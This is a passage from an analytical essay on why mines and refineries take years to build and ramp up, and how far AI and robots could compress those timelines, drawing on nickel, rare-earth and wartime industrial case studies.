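These drawbacks apply to machines that carry their own motors. Pumps, conveyors, crushers and most machine tools can use induction motors, as many already do. As with copper, a loop could therefore reserve its rare earths for walking robots and put other robots on wheels or rails, where an extra 30 kilograms matters much less.

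## Why refineries take years to build and to reach full output

Ore passes through a smelter or chemical plant in days or weeks, but it usually takes years to build the plant and reach its designed output. Engineers first test the process on the ore and design the plant. Contractors then build it, and during the ramp-up the operators find and fix whatever keeps output below the designed level. The ranges below are rough and based mostly on the plants described in this section.

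| Period | New process or unfamiliar ore | Close copy of a working plant |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and design | 2–6 years | Under a year |
| Construction | 2–5 years | 1–2 years |
| Ramp-up | 2–5 years, sometimes never complete | 3–12 months |

A refinery doesn't have to add all this time to the 16 years that an average mine takes, because its owner can test and build it while the mine's permits and funding are pending. Building a refinery causes a separate delay when ore is available but nobody nearby can process it, as with American rare earths. Andersen (2026), in *Den största flaskhalsen i USA:s mineraljakt är inte tillgången till fyndigheter*, cites the retired general Charles Flynn as saying that about 90% of the rare earths mined in the United States still go abroad for processing.

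### Testing the process on the ore

Two ores with nearly the same amount of metal can need different plants. In ALTA Metallurgical Services' *Proceedings of ALTA 2024 Nickel-Cobalt-Copper Sessions* (2024), Taufiq Hidayat and colleagues give the composition of nickel ores from Obi Island in Indonesia and Murrin Murrin in Western Australia. Both contain 1.2% to 1.4% nickel, but the Australian ore contains 4.0% magnesium and the Indonesian ore 1.6%. Magnesium uses up about four times its weight in sulphuric acid. If all the magnesium dissolves, the Australian ore needs nearly 100 kilograms more acid per tonne of ore.

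Engineers start with laboratory tests on a few kilograms of ore and then build a small plant that runs continuously. The mining company Vale planned to use a new process at its nickel refinery in Long Harbour, Newfoundland, so it first ran the process at one ten-thousandth of full size and then at one hundredth. For a refinery with a capacity of 50,000 tonnes of nickel a year, those scales correspond to about 14 kilograms and 1.4 tonnes a day. The larger test plant finished its work in mid-2008, and the full refinery produced its first nickel in July 2014.

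A continuous plant reveals problems that a test in a flask cannot, because most refineries reuse their liquids. If a plant recycles 95% of its liquid on each pass, an impurity in the ore builds up to twenty times the amount each pass adds. Getting within 5% of that level takes nearly 60 passes, or two months if each pass takes a day. Corrosion and clogged pipes can take even longer to appear. Large tanks also shed heat much more slowly for their volume, because a tank ten times as wide and tall holds a thousand times as much liquid but has only a hundred times the surface.

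Builders of copper smelters can skip some of this work by comparing their plans with dozens of existing plants. Makers of rare earths, graphite or gallium have fewer plants to learn from, and Verbaan concludes in *Industry Track Record in Ramping-up Critical Mineral Projects* that they may therefore need extra engineering studies and test plants. Some new methods are still at an early stage. For example, the U.S. Department of Energy has chosen USA Rare Earth to build a pilot plant in Oklahoma for a separation process that has so far run only at laboratory scale.

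### Construction

A large chemical plant usually takes two to three years to build. Builders spend part of that time waiting for kilns, pressure vessels and large transformers, which manufacturers make to order. Delays are common. Darryn Quayle of the engineering company Worley told S&P Global that for 15 years mining projects have not normally finished on time and on budget.

A finished plant may also have to wait for its licence. The Australian company Lynas began building a rare-earth refinery in Malaysia in 2010, but the government didn't issue its operating licence until September 2012, after protests over the thorium in its waste.

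### Why output starts low

Once a plant is complete, crews test each machine empty, run water through the whole system and then feed it ore in growing amounts. The plant can still perform badly even if every step works fairly well. Suppose it has ten steps in a row with no storage between them, and each step works 95% of the time. If breakdowns are independent, the whole plant works only 0.95¹⁰ of the time, or about 60%. Raising each step to 99% brings the plant up to about 90%, but this requires finding and fixing the causes of most breakdowns at all ten steps. Storage tanks between the steps help because the other steps can keep running during a short stoppage at one of them.

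Ramp-up also takes about three times as many operators and maintenance workers as normal running, according to MacKinnon, Mackey and McNulty in *Mcnulty Curves*. Owners often realize this too late, or have no money left for the modifications that nearly every new plant needs.

*Accelerating Plant Commissioning* (2025) cites a survey of how long processing plants at new mines took to reach their planned performance. The plants generally recovered the planned share of the metal within six months, but took two and a half years on average to process ore at the planned rate. Only 30% reached that rate within a year, and 10% still had not after four. If output rises steadily from zero to full over two and a half years, the plant loses as much production as it would from a fifteen-month delay. Output at most plants rises faster at first, so the typical loss is probably smaller.

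### McNulty's start-up curves

The metallurgist Terry McNulty published the standard comparison of ramp-ups in 1998. He plotted the output of 41 metallurgical and chemical plants, as a percentage of designed capacity, against the time since start-up. The plants fell into four groups, called series, each with its own average curve. Series 1 plants reach full capacity within two or three years, while Series 4 plants are still at roughly half capacity after three. Hatch's *The Ramp up Series Beyond the Curves* (2025) lists the traits that go with each series.

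| Series | Typical traits |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mature technology, thorough pilot tests, experienced staff |
| 2 | Equipment of a new type or size, tests incomplete or on the wrong samples, or very hot or corrosive conditions |
| 3 | Very little pilot testing, poorly understood ore, serious design flaws, rushed engineering |
| 4 | Poorly understood chemistry, prototypes at two or more critical steps, undersized equipment |

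McNulty and others have since extended the comparison to about 140 plants. MacKinnon and colleagues report that about half of them followed the Series 1 curve and the other half failed to reach designed capacity in a reasonable time. Hatch's *Part 5 The ramp up series Beyond the curves* (2026) reports that a quarter of all ramp-ups still fail, presumably counting only the worst cases. Among the 81 plants McNulty studied in 2014, the best 23 started up even faster than the Series 1 average.

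New technology tends to slow a plant's start-up. *The Impact of Commissioning and Start-Up Performance on a Mining/Metallurgical Project* (Mackey and Nesset, 2003) describes a correlation between the time to full capacity and the amount of innovation in the design. Hatch blames poor preparation, because some novel plants have started well after careful testing and some conventional ones have failed. Both can be right if novel plants need more testing and often don't get it. But McNulty grouped the plants by their results before listing what they had in common, and people look harder for mistakes when explaining a failure than when explaining a success. These lists may therefore make failures look more predictable than they were.

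Hurried engineering is one of the Series 3 traits, so a builder who skips tests to save time may lose that time in the ramp-up. This is a bad trade for most companies. In MacKinnon and colleagues' example of a $397 million gold plant, a project that follows the Series 2 curve loses almost half the value it would have had with a Series 1 start.

A self-replicating industry might still skip the tests. Suppose two years of testing let a plant run at full output from its first day, while an identical untested plant starts two years earlier but runs at half its designed output. The untested plant stays ahead in total production for its first four years. If the industry doubles every year, early metal is worth far more than late metal, so it could be reasonable to accept a poor first plant and use it as the test for the next one. However, the untested plant would need twice as much equipment per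 tonne of metal, and it might never work at all.

### One nickel process, three ramp-ups

High-pressure acid leaching extracts nickel from soft, iron-rich tropical ores. Titanium-lined steel vessels hold the ore in sulphuric acid at about 250 °C until the nickel dissolves. Three plants that use the process ramped up very differently.

| Plant | First nickel | Designed output (tonnes a year) | Result |
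|---|---|---|---|
| Murrin Murrin, Australia | 1999 | 45,000 | About 30,000 tonnes a year a decade later |
| Ramu, Papua New Guinea | 2012 | About 32,000 | Full output in 2017 |
| Huayue, Indonesia | End of 2021 | 60,000 | Full output during 2022 |

Murrin Murrin was one of three Australian plants that started at about the same time, when there was little commercial experience with the process. A Chinese state company built Ramu, its first plant of this kind. The Chinese engineering institute ENFI worked on Ramu and later on Indonesian plants, so the engineers behind the fast start had already worked on a slow one. Huayue's main owner is Huayou, which also opened the Arcadia lithium mine in Zimbabwe quickly.

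Some of the improvement probably came from the ore. According to Hidayat and colleagues, ore from North Morowali, in the same part of Indonesia as Huayue, contains about 21% silica and 2.8% magnesium, compared with 42% and 4.0% at Murrin Murrin. Easier ore can't explain all of the improvement, because the four or five years at Ramu included a long series of repairs and changes that later builders could plan for.

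### Rare-earth plants outside China

Lynas fed its first ore into the Malaysian refinery in November 2012. The first stage was designed to produce 11,000 tonnes of rare-earth oxides a year. Output was about 4,000 tonnes in the year to June 2014 and 8,800 the next year. It did not exceed the designed capacity until the year to June 2016, when it reached 12,600 tonnes. Lynas used solvent extraction, a decades-old process, but few people outside China had recent experience running it at this scale. Prices had also collapsed after 2011, so for part of the time the company had little reason to hurry.

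Phoenix Tailings, an American start-up, is trying to move faster. It announced in October 2026 that it will build a commercial plant in Rochester (Smith, 2026, *Phoenix Tailings to build $375-million rare earths facility in New York state*). The plant is to produce over 4,400 tons of oxides a year by 2028, according to The Northern Miner's *Phoenix Tailings to build $375M rare earth plant in New York* (2026). That leaves at most 26 months for construction and ramp-up together.

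The planned Rochester plant would also be much larger than Phoenix Tailings' earlier plants. Argus Media's *Phoenix Tailings raises $76mn for US REE plant* describes an existing plant that makes 40 tonnes a year and a second one at Exeter, New Hampshire, with a planned initial output of 200 tonnes and a capacity of 500. The company opened Exeter in October 2025, according to Magnetics Magazine's *Phoenix Tailings Opens Rare Earth Metallization Facility*. Rochester would make about 4,000 tonnes, eight times Exeter's capacity. The comparison is loose because Exeter makes finished metals, a different step from producing oxides, so experience there will only partly carry over.

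North American Mining's *Pentagon commits $500M to Phoenix Tailings' Freedom Facility* (2026) describes a refinery, possibly the same one, that would buy material from several mines and recyclers and begin initial operations in 2028. Mixed feed makes the chemistry harder to keep steady, and poor knowledge of the feed is another of McNulty's Series 3 traits. The plant could plausibly make its first shipment in 2028, but reaching full output that year would make it one of the fastest on record to ramp up.

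Producers outside the top supplier country have learned to refine rare earths, but slowly. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) reports that new American plants and higher output in Malaysia cut the top supplier's share of rare-earth refining from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025. The share would fall to 70% by 2035 if every planned project opened on time.

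### What the fast builders had in common

Indonesia built most of its nickel industry in little more than a decade. Hidayat and colleagues count more than 50 nickel plants in operation. Most of the smelters use the same basic design, in which a rotating kiln about 100 metres long dries and heats the ore and an electric furnace then melts it. Builders could therefore order familiar equipment and move crews from one site to the next. Most plants also have their own power stations, so builders didn't have to wait for the national grid.

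The Indonesian government helped by banning exports of raw nickel ore. Miners then had to sell to local smelters, which gave investors a reliable supply. Tax holidays made the plants more profitable. The policy worked so well that in 2022 the government stopped approving new smelters of this type, though it let companies finish those already approved.

Chinese companies have done the same with other materials. China accounted for over 90% of the growth in copper smelting after 2005, and its share of world capacity rose from about 15% to 50% by 2025, according to IEA's *Executive summary*. In polysilicon, the Chinese producer Daqo started building a plant for 100,000 tonnes a year in Inner Mongolia in 2022 and reached full output by mid-2023. Daqo had already built several plants with the same process.

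Fast plants usually had a familiar design, nearby suppliers, an experienced crew, a helpful government and plenty of money all at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Ramu had a Chinese builder with access to Chinese suppliers, but it still took years to reach full output because nobody involved had run such a plant before. This suggests that good suppliers and money speed up construction, while experience matters most in the ramp-up.

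The first refinery of each kind therefore takes a replication loop the longest. The second can use the same drawings, machines and operating settings if the ore is similar. The loop could also start by buying a plant that already runs. Copper smelters outside China used less than 70% of their capacity in 2025, and the fees they earn for processing concentrate had fallen to zero, because concentrate is scarce. Buying an idle smelter would therefore save construction time, but the loop would still need a supply of concentrate.

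### Equipment and acid

Building a refinery outside the leading producer countries costs 20% to over 150% more, and running it costs about 50% more, according to the IEA. The agency looked in particular at rare earths for magnets, lithium chemicals for battery cathodes, graphite for battery anodes and gallium for chips. For all four, a lack of suppliers and expertise makes projects significantly slower and more expensive.

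Only a handful of companies outside China sell the key equipment for processing graphite. Very pure gallium, and the chips made from it, depend on one or two specialised suppliers. New plants wait longer and pay more for such machines, as they do for the equipment used to treat magnets with dysprosium. After the machines arrive, operators still need time to adjust the process until the product is consistent enough for battery or chip makers to certify it.

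The IEA attributes these gaps to the concentration of industry in a few countries. They would shrink if other countries built more plants, because equipment makers would then have customers there. A self-replicating robot industry that can make its own kilns and pumps does not have to wait for suppliers, but it must first work out how to build each machine. It can also certify its own materials, and may accept slightly worse batteries to save time.

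Refineries also face a shortage of sulphuric acid, which they use to process copper, lithium, nickel and rare earths. Most of the acid is made from sulphur that oil and gas plants remove from their products. The Middle East supplies about a quarter of the world's sulphur, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 disrupted shipments. In May, China restricted its acid exports. Acid then became the largest cost of producing some minerals, ahead of energy.

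A closed loop with a copper smelter would have plenty of sulfuric acid. Smelting the roughly 200 kilograms of copper in a robot and its share of the plant would produce up to 600 kilograms of acid, while cracking enough rare-earth concentrate for the robot's magnets takes perhaps 25 kilograms. Nickel ores like those processed at Huayue need far more, but the loop could use nickel-free batteries.

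### The shortage of engineers

The U.S. Department of Energy expects the country to need about 6,000 new mining engineers over the next ten years, or 600 a year. Andersen reports estimates of 170 to 285 graduates a year in mining and mineral engineering. China produces more than 3,000, according to The Star's *To compete with China, US needs to rebuild rare earth talent* (2026). The number of American mining schools has fallen from 25 to 14 since 1982, according to NETL's *Mining and Critical Minerals Workforce Hub*. In August 2026, the department proposed spending up to $100 million on training. It hopes to double the number of graduates within two years, which would nearly meet the need if the higher estimate is correct.

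These figures cover mining in general and provide little information about the specialists a rare-earth refinery needs. At least eleven Chinese universities and colleges teach rare earths as a subject. China has thousands of specialists in separating and refining them, while Western countries have only a few. *Rare earth talent scramble lures 86-year-old from retirement* (Lorinc, 2026) profiles one of the Western specialists, Jack Lifton, who began separating rare earths in the 1960s and now advises American companies. The French company Carester also relies on engineers in their eighties to design plants.

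Aclara Resources, which is developing a refinery in Louisiana, has had to hire mostly recent graduates with no experience of rare earths. Its chief executive, Ramon Barua, admits this doesn't guarantee the plant will work on its first day. Energy Fuels has had an easier start because its staff already knew how to process uranium, which uses some of the same methods.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

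Experienced operators know things that no manual contains, such as what a kiln sounds like before it jams or which alarm they can safely ignore. The ramp-up literature calls this practical wisdom. Hatch considers it a main reason some teams succeed, and attributes its loss partly to a wave of retirements. Companies act as if this knowledge is valuable. Lorinc reports that MP Materials sued USA Rare Earth in May 2026, accusing it of hiring away eight employees and obtaining confidential information. USA Rare Earth has also bought 12.5% of Carester, partly to gain access to its engineers.

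The Ramu nickel plant took between four and five years to reach full output and the Huayue plant took less than one, so such knowledge saved at most about four years. The true saving is smaller, because Huayue also had better equipment, and some of the experience from Ramu was recorded in drawings and specifications that anyone could copy.

AI could learn much of this knowledge from plant data. Modern refineries record thousands of temperatures, flows and pressures every minute, and an AI system could study years of these records from many plants. Human operators take a career to build up such experience and then retire, whereas one trained system could run every refinery in the loop. Robots could also collect information that plants don't record now, including sounds and vibrations.

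The data is hard to get because most recent experience with rare earths belongs to Chinese companies, and China restricts exports of the technology for refining them and making magnets. A small group could buy a share in a working refinery, much as USA Rare Earth bought a share in Carester's design business, or it could hire a refinery's staff. Otherwise it would have to learn by experiment. It could run a hundred small test plants at once, each with different settings, but if the recycled liquid needs about two months to settle, each test would take that long, allowing about six rounds a year. A hundred plants would make each round far more informative, but problems such as slow corrosion would still take a year to appear.

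Hatch points out that ramp-ups still fail even though engineers now have much better models than in 1998. Most of the causes it lists are known mistakes, such as shortened studies, too few tests and unrealistic schedules. An AI system could avoid many of them by checking every design against past failures, but it would still have to decide how much testing to skip when its owner wants metal quickly.

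## Which delays automation could shorten

A mining or refining project takes years because it involves thinking and paperwork, physical labour, and processes whose speed doesn't depend on how many machines are on site. Capable AI could do most of the thinking quickly, and plentiful robots could do the labour, but neither would make ordinary concrete harden sooner. Most steps involve more than one of the three.

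| Step | Thinking and paperwork | Physical labour | Processes with their own pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling out a deposit | Choosing holes, modelling the ore | Drilling, preparing samples | |
| Testing the ore | Planning and interpreting tests | Running test plants | Leaching, recycled liquids settling |
| Feasibility study and design | Nearly all of it | | |
| Permits and consent | Applications and reviews | Field surveys | Seasons, hearings, court cases |
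| Opening the mine | Planning the pit or tunnels | Removing rock, sinking shafts | Draining wet ground |
| Building the plant | Scheduling, ordering | Earthworks, assembly, making equipment | Concrete hardening, furnace linings drying |
| Ramp-up | Diagnosing faults | Repairs and changes | Solutions settling, slow corrosion |

### Thinking and paperwork

Automation would probably shorten feasibility studies the most. Detailed engineering is expensive, so companies now put it off until a cheaper study looks promising. If AI makes engineering cheap, a builder can start a full design at the first drill hole and revise it as each laboratory result arrives. The study would then finish a few days or weeks after the last test.

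AI can also reduce the number of drill holes needed. Exploration software can generate thousands of possible models of the rock that all fit the existing measurements, then pick the hole that would rule out the most models. After each result, the software discards the models that no longer fit and picks again. However, this means some holes can't be drilled until the results from others are in.

Mingomba, a copper project in Zambia, is a prominent test of this approach. KoBold Metals, a Californian company that explores with its own AI software, acquired it in December 2022 and then found a rich, previously unknown ore body, according to Bloomberg's *KoBold starts work on Zambian copper mine* (2026). KoBold broke ground on 29 April 2026. It expects the first output in the early 2030s and says that similar projects typically take more than 15 years (KoBold Metals, *Breaking Ground at Mingomba*,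 2026).

The comparison probably makes Mingomba look faster than it is. Industry averages usually count from the discovery of a deposit, while KoBold bought an existing project. KoBold also broke ground early in the process. Six weeks earlier, it was still applying for permits and expected to start sinking the shaft in early 2027, according to Reuters' *KoBold Metals targets early-2030s copper output at Zambia project* (2026). Mining Indaba's *KoBold Metals breaks ground on $2.3 billion Mingomba mine* (2026) reports that construction began before the full engineering studies were complete. Those studies are due in early 2027, a little over four years after the purchase. The Arcadia lithium mine reached the same stage 28 months after drilling began, but its ore is near the surface and Mingomba's is about 1,700 metres down, so the difference is weak evidence of how much time the software saved.

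KoBold's remaining work is mostly physical. If Mingomba opens in 2032, it will have taken nine years from purchase to opening, roughly five of them after shaft sinking began. KoBold has never built a mine, and this one will be among the deepest of its kind, in a district with some of the wettest underground mines in the world.

Permitting involves both paperwork that AI could do and decisions that people insist on making themselves. An AI system could draft an environmental impact statement in a day, and an agency could use another to check it. But the field surveys behind the statement usually cover at least a year, because rivers, groundwater and wildlife change with the seasons. Hearings, negotiations and lawsuits follow, and these often involve people who want to delay or stop the project. A government that badly wants a mine can remove most of these steps by law, but a small group would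 have to persuade a government to do so.

### Physical labour

Driverless trucks are already common in some countries. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 surface-mine haul trucks that drove themselves or had the equipment to do so in July 2026.

| Country | 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 562 | 2,090 | 3,843 |
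| Australia | 927 | 1,024 | |

The earlier figures come from Mining Technology. China's autonomous fleet grew almost sevenfold in two years, but autonomous equipment still makes up only an estimated 4.2% of all trucks, surface drills and underground loaders in the world's mines, according to the same source. In Australia, the share among haul trucks is well over 10%.

These counts measure how many machines companies have bought, which is only indirect evidence that the machines work better. By Rio Tinto's own figures, its driverless trucks in Western Australia each worked about 700 hours more in 2017 than its trucks with drivers, at a cost about 15% lower. If an ordinary truck works 6,000 hours a year, the gain is about 12%, enough to shorten a year of removing rock by five or six weeks. That is less than 1% of a 16-year lead time, so driverless trucks do little to open a new mine sooner.

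Mariana Minerals, a San Francisco start-up, wants to automate the whole mining and refining business. It bought a small copper mine and refinery in Lisbon Valley, Utah, in late 2025, renamed it Copper One and restarted mining in April 2026. In its announcement of the restart, Mariana Minerals (2026) describes three connected software systems. MineOS coordinates the driverless trucks, remotely supervised drills and four-legged inspection robots. PlantOS monitors the chemistry, flows and temperatures in the refinery, predicts when they will drift and adjusts the chemicals. CapitalProjectOS combines the engineering, purchasing and construction schedules of new projects, so the company can see early when one late item will hold up others.

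| | What has happened | What Mariana plans |
|---|---|---|
| Copper One output | About 2,500 tons of copper a year under the previous owner | 50,000 tonnes a year by 2030 |
| Copper One staff | About 80 at the restart | Nearly 300 |
| Lithium One, Texas | Site preparation began in July 2025 | Commercial production in early 2027 |
| Company as a whole | About $400 million raised by August 2026 | Ten commercial-scale projects in ten years |

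Bloomberg's *Horowitz-Backed Firm to Revive Idled Utah Copper Mine* (2026) gives the previous output, and OK Energy Today's *First Texas water lithium extraction plant to begin* (2025) gives the dates for Lithium One. The copper target requires a twentyfold increase, or roughly a doubling every year. Mariana also counts copper from recycled scrap, which would make the target easier to reach than it sounds.

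Copper One shows how quickly an owner can restart an existing mine. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Autonomous copper mine restarts in southern Utah as hiring expected to increase* (2026) reports that Mariana is mining under permits the site already had. The pit, refinery and ore heaps were also already there, so the restart doesn't test whether the software can shorten the years before a new mine opens. Lithium One is a better test because Mariana is building it on bare ground, and reaching production in about 20 months would be fast for an American plant. But it extracts lithium from the salty water that oil and gas wells bring up, so nobody has to find or uncover any ore.

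Mariana's chief executive, Turner Caldwell, thinks the world needs around 500 new mines and refineries in the next ten years and doesn't have the people to build them. Reuters' *Mariana Minerals raises $310m to expand US critical minerals projects* (2026) reports that the company has a goal of ten projects, which would be 2% of that number. For the rest to be built, the software would have to spread to many other builders, or robots would have to replace most of the missing workers.

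General-purpose robots would speed up construction much more than driverless trucks do. A building site that works 60 hours a week is idle almost two-thirds of the time. Robots could work nearly all 168 hours, so a crew of the same size, working no faster than people, would finish in a little over a third of the time. Average mine construction time would fall from 2.6 years to about eleven months. More robots could cut this further, until they got in each other's way. Work that crews already do around the clock, such as sinking a shaft, would gain nothing from longer hours.

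### Waiting for large equipment

Large equipment can take longer to arrive than the building takes to construct. A big grinding mill typically arrives one to two years after the order, and large power transformers have recently taken two to four years. At Thacker Pass, a lithium mine under construction in Nevada, the major equipment takes about 18 months to make and ship, according to Skillings. A planned lithium refinery in Oklahoma is scheduled to take about 24 months from the start of major work to mechanical completion, according to the Oklahoma Department of Commerce. Huayou's processing plant at Arcadia took only nine months.

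Most of that waiting time is spent in a factory's order queue, and building the transformer takes a few months. Workers stack thin sheets of steel into a core, wind the copper coils, dry the paper insulation under heat and vacuum, fill the tank with oil and test the finished unit. Winding is slow, skilled handwork that robots could do in parallel at many stations. More transformer factories would remove the queue, but they have to be built first.

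Delays for mills are harder to shorten because few foundries can cast the largest parts, and few machine tools can cut a gear more than ten metres across. A builder can instead buy ten smaller mills in place of one large one. They take more steel, floor space and maintenance, but many more factories can make them. The same approach works for pumps, kilns and transformers. Builders of a fast-growing self-replicating industry would probably choose equipment that the industry could reproduce quickly, even if it were somewhat less efficient.

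### Processes with their own pace

Today's crew rates are the clearest measure of the physical pace of mining. The figures below are rough ranges from ordinary engineering practice.

| Process | Usual pace or duration | Effect of more machines |
|---|---|---|
| Core drilling | 30–50 metres per rig per day | Faster, with more rigs |
| Removing rock above the ore | About 80,000 tonnes per large shovel per day | Faster, until the pit is crowded |
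| Sinking a shaft | 2–4 metres a day | Almost none |
| Driving a tunnel | 4–8 metres a day at each face | Faster only with more than one face |
| Ordinary concrete hardening | About 70% of full strength in a week, the rest by 28 days | None |
| Heap-leaching oxidised copper ore | 2–6 months per layer | None on the wait, but more output |
| Heap-leaching copper sulphides | A year or more | None on the wait, but more output |

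Robots could help most with removing overburden, the soil and waste rock above a deposit. Seven large shovels can move 100 million tonnes in six months, and 14 can do it in three. But each shovel needs a stretch of open rock face and a road wide enough for its trucks, and the pit has to go down in steps so the walls don't collapse. Open pits seldom deepen by more than about 150 metres a year. Extra machines therefore save much more time at a wide, shallow deposit than at a narrow, deep one.

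To sink a shaft, workers drill holes in the floor, blast, clear the fumes, lift out the broken rock and line the new stretch of wall with concrete, then start again. The shaft is only six to ten metres wide, so there is no room for a second crew at the bottom. Even so, the usual pace is well short of the physical limit. In March 1962, a crew at the Buffelsfontein gold mine in South Africa sank 381 metres in a month, or about 12 metres a day. Robots could save some time in each cycle because they wouldn't have to wait for the fumes to clear.

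Water can slow shaft sinking considerably. Before digging through wet ground, crews often pump cement into the cracks or freeze the surrounding rock with pipes of cold brine. Freezing can take months because heat moves slowly through rock, but placing more pipes closer together shortens the wait. Draining a whole district takes longer, and the time depends on how easily water flows through the rock.

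A sloping tunnel avoids the shaft but is much longer. At a slope of one in seven, reaching ore 1,700 metres down takes about 12 kilometres of tunnel. Digging that from one end at six metres a day would take five and a half years. A tunnel-boring machine averaging 20 metres a day would need about 20 months, close to the time a shaft takes. Crews can also dig a long tunnel from several points at once if they first sink small shafts to reach them.

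Builders can avoid some of the other waits by changing materials or methods. Rapid-hardening cement can carry a load within a day, and steel piles need no hardening. Heap leaching, in which weak acid trickles through a pile of crushed ore and dissolves the copper, is harder to speed up because the acid has to soak into each piece of rock. Finer crushing helps but can clog the heap. A builder could instead grind and float a sulphide ore, or dissolve an oxidised ore in stirred tanks within hours, but both options take more equipment and energy.

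Block caving, the method planned for the deep Resolution copper deposit in Arizona, is another slow process. Miners undercut the ore so that it breaks under its own weight and falls into tunnels below, and the broken zone grows upward through the rock. If they draw the ore out faster than the rock above breaks, an empty space can form and collapse suddenly. They therefore start by drawing a few tens of centimetres of ore height a day or less, and such mines often take years to reach full output. More machines would help prepare a wider area for caving, but wouldn't make the rock break faster.

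### American wartime expansion

The United States expanded several materials industries very quickly in the 1940s without robots or AI, mainly by spending public money, giving war plants priority for steel and labour, and ignoring most of the usual reasons for delay. Annual output, in thousands of tonnes, was roughly as follows:

| Year | Bauxite mined | Aluminium | Magnesium | Synthetic rubber |
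|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 450 | 187 | 6 | 3 |
| 1941 | 950 | 280 | 15 | 8 |
| 1942 | 2,600 | 473 | 44 | 23 |
| 1943 | 6,300 | 835 | 167 | 235 |
| 1944 | 2,900 | 704 | 143 | 770 |
| 1945 | 1,000 | 449 | 30 | 830 |

Between 1940 and 1943, aluminium output doubled about every 17 months and magnesium output every seven or eight. Both then fell because the military had enough. Denain and Rivière calculate that synthetic rubber output grew 4.65-fold per year, but stress that building the industry from almost nothing took four years. They give 2.8-fold for American fighter planes and 4.47-fold for tanks, whose makers could convert existing car factories. Once the first new chemical plants were running, their output grew at least as fast as that of the converted factories.

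Bauxite is the most useful mining example. German submarines were sinking ships that carried the ore from South America, so the government turned to deposits in Arkansas. American output rose fourteenfold in three years. Geologists already knew these deposits, much of the ore was near the surface, and few people were in a position to object.

The success of the magnesium plants depended heavily on copying a process that already worked. Dow Chemical, the only American producer at the start, built a plant in Texas to extract the metal from seawater and made the first ingot in January 1941, about ten months after construction began. Basic Magnesium in Nevada copied a working British plant and produced its first metal in August 1942, less than a year after site work started. Henry Kaiser's plant in California was built with the same urgency, but it used a process that nobody had run at that scale,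 suffered fires and never came close to its planned output.

Some of the speed also came from projects started long before the war. New aluminium smelters in the Pacific Northwest ran on power from the Bonneville and Grand Coulee dams, both begun in 1933. Without the dams, the smelters would have had to wait for electricity or take it from other users. A builder today could finish a smelter in a year and still wait much longer for its power supply.

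Urgency alone therefore cut the time needed to build familiar plants and open mines on known, shallow ore to between one and three years. But that urgency came from a government that could order factories to change products, ration metal and overrule local objections. A small group might match the government's spending on a few sites but would have none of those powers.

### The slowest remaining step

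Amdahl's law gives the gain from speeding up only part of a job. It is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who made the argument in 1967 about programs that can run only partly in parallel. If a share p of the original time becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

S = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Suppose physical work takes 40% of a 16-year mining project, the middle of the rough range estimated in "Why a new mine takes a decade or more". The other 60% goes to studies, permits, fundraising and idle years. If AI made that part ten times faster, the whole project would take 7.4 years, which is only 2.2 times faster. Even if AI cut that part to zero, the physical work would still take 6.4 years, so the project could be at most 2.5 times faster unless the physical work also sped up.

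The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. When steps overlap, the total time depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each must finish before the next can start. Speeding up a step outside this chain does not shorten the total time.

### Compressed schedules for two mines

The schedules below estimate how soon a builder with capable AI and plentiful robots could get the first concentrate from a shallow copper deposit and from a deep one. Both are based on the following assumptions.

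- Earlier exploration has found the deposit, and the builder owns it.
- The government grants every permit by the time the builder needs it, and nobody stops the work in court.
- Money, robots and mining machines are available from the first day.
- Mills and transformers arrive within nine months, because the builder has a stock of them or controls the factories.
- Roads, power and water are near enough to finish before the mill does.
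- The mill is a close copy of one that works, and takes nine months to build, like Huayou's plant at Arcadia.

For the open pit, 20 rigs, each drilling 40 metres a day, finish 300 holes of 300 metres in just under four months. Seven large shovels then remove 100 million tonnes of overburden. The deep deposit, like Mingomba, lies 1,700 metres down. Twenty rigs drill 60 holes of 1,800 metres in three rounds, each rig drilling 30 metres a day, while other crews seal the wet ground around the shafts. Crews sink two shafts side by side, each at three metres a day. They then spend three months fitting the shafts with hoists and pumps, and drive 1,200 metres of tunnel to the ore at five metres a day.

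| Step | Open pit (months from start) | Deep mine (months from start) |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling | 0–4 | 0–6 |
| Ore tests and design | 1–5 | 1–7 |
| Removing overburden | 4–10 | |
| Sinking shafts | | 6–25 |
| Fitting out shafts | | 25–28 |
| Tunnels to the ore | | 28–36 |
| Building the mill | 5–14 | Any nine months between 7 and 36 |
| First ore through the mill | 14–15 | 36–37 |

The open pit would take 15 months and the deep mine just over three years, compared with an average of 16 years today. Both estimates are optimistic because they include no time for setbacks such as a flooded shaft, a collapsed wall or ore that differs from the model. They also cover only the time to first output. The mill would need another 3 to 12 months to reach its design capacity if it starts up like other close copies of existing mills, and the deep mine would need many more tunnels before it could supply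 enough ore to keep the mill running at capacity.

A builder would finish a refinery within either schedule by copying a working plant and starting early. An unfamiliar ore could make it late, because the test plants would still need months to reach steady operation.

Permits affect the schedule more than anything in the table. If permitting takes two years and the builder does the drilling and design in the meantime, the open pit takes 34 months in total. If permitting takes seven years, the total is almost eight years, and faster robots would hardly shorten it. The schedules are therefore realistic only for a government, a group with a very cooperative government, or sites that already have their permits.

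The remaining delays differ between the two mines. In the open pit, the mill is the last item to finish. Building it in three months instead of nine would bring the first output forward from month 15 to month 11. Building it in a week would gain nothing more, because removing the overburden would still take until month 10. In the deep mine, the shafts alone take 19 of the 37 months, so making every other step instantaneous would less than double the speed. At the Buffelsfontein pace, sinking would take less than five months and the whole project about 23. It is doubtful that anyone could keep up that pace for 1,700 metres in ground as wet as Mingomba's.

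### Binder's estimate of two to three weeks

Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that most plants would take two to three weeks to build, and the hottest ones, such as aluminium pots and porcelain kilns, up to five weeks. These times are shorter than the one to six months assumed earlier in the study because they are estimates of how fast an advanced economy could reproduce a solar power system it had designed for rapid growth.

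Binder had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, estimate construction times for 36 kinds of plant from the list of materials in each. In these engineering estimates, producing the materials to build a plant takes a day or two, and putting up the building and assembling the machinery takes a week or two. Starting the plant is quick, except where a brick lining has to warm up slowly to avoid cracking, which adds one to two weeks. Nobody has built such plants at that speed.

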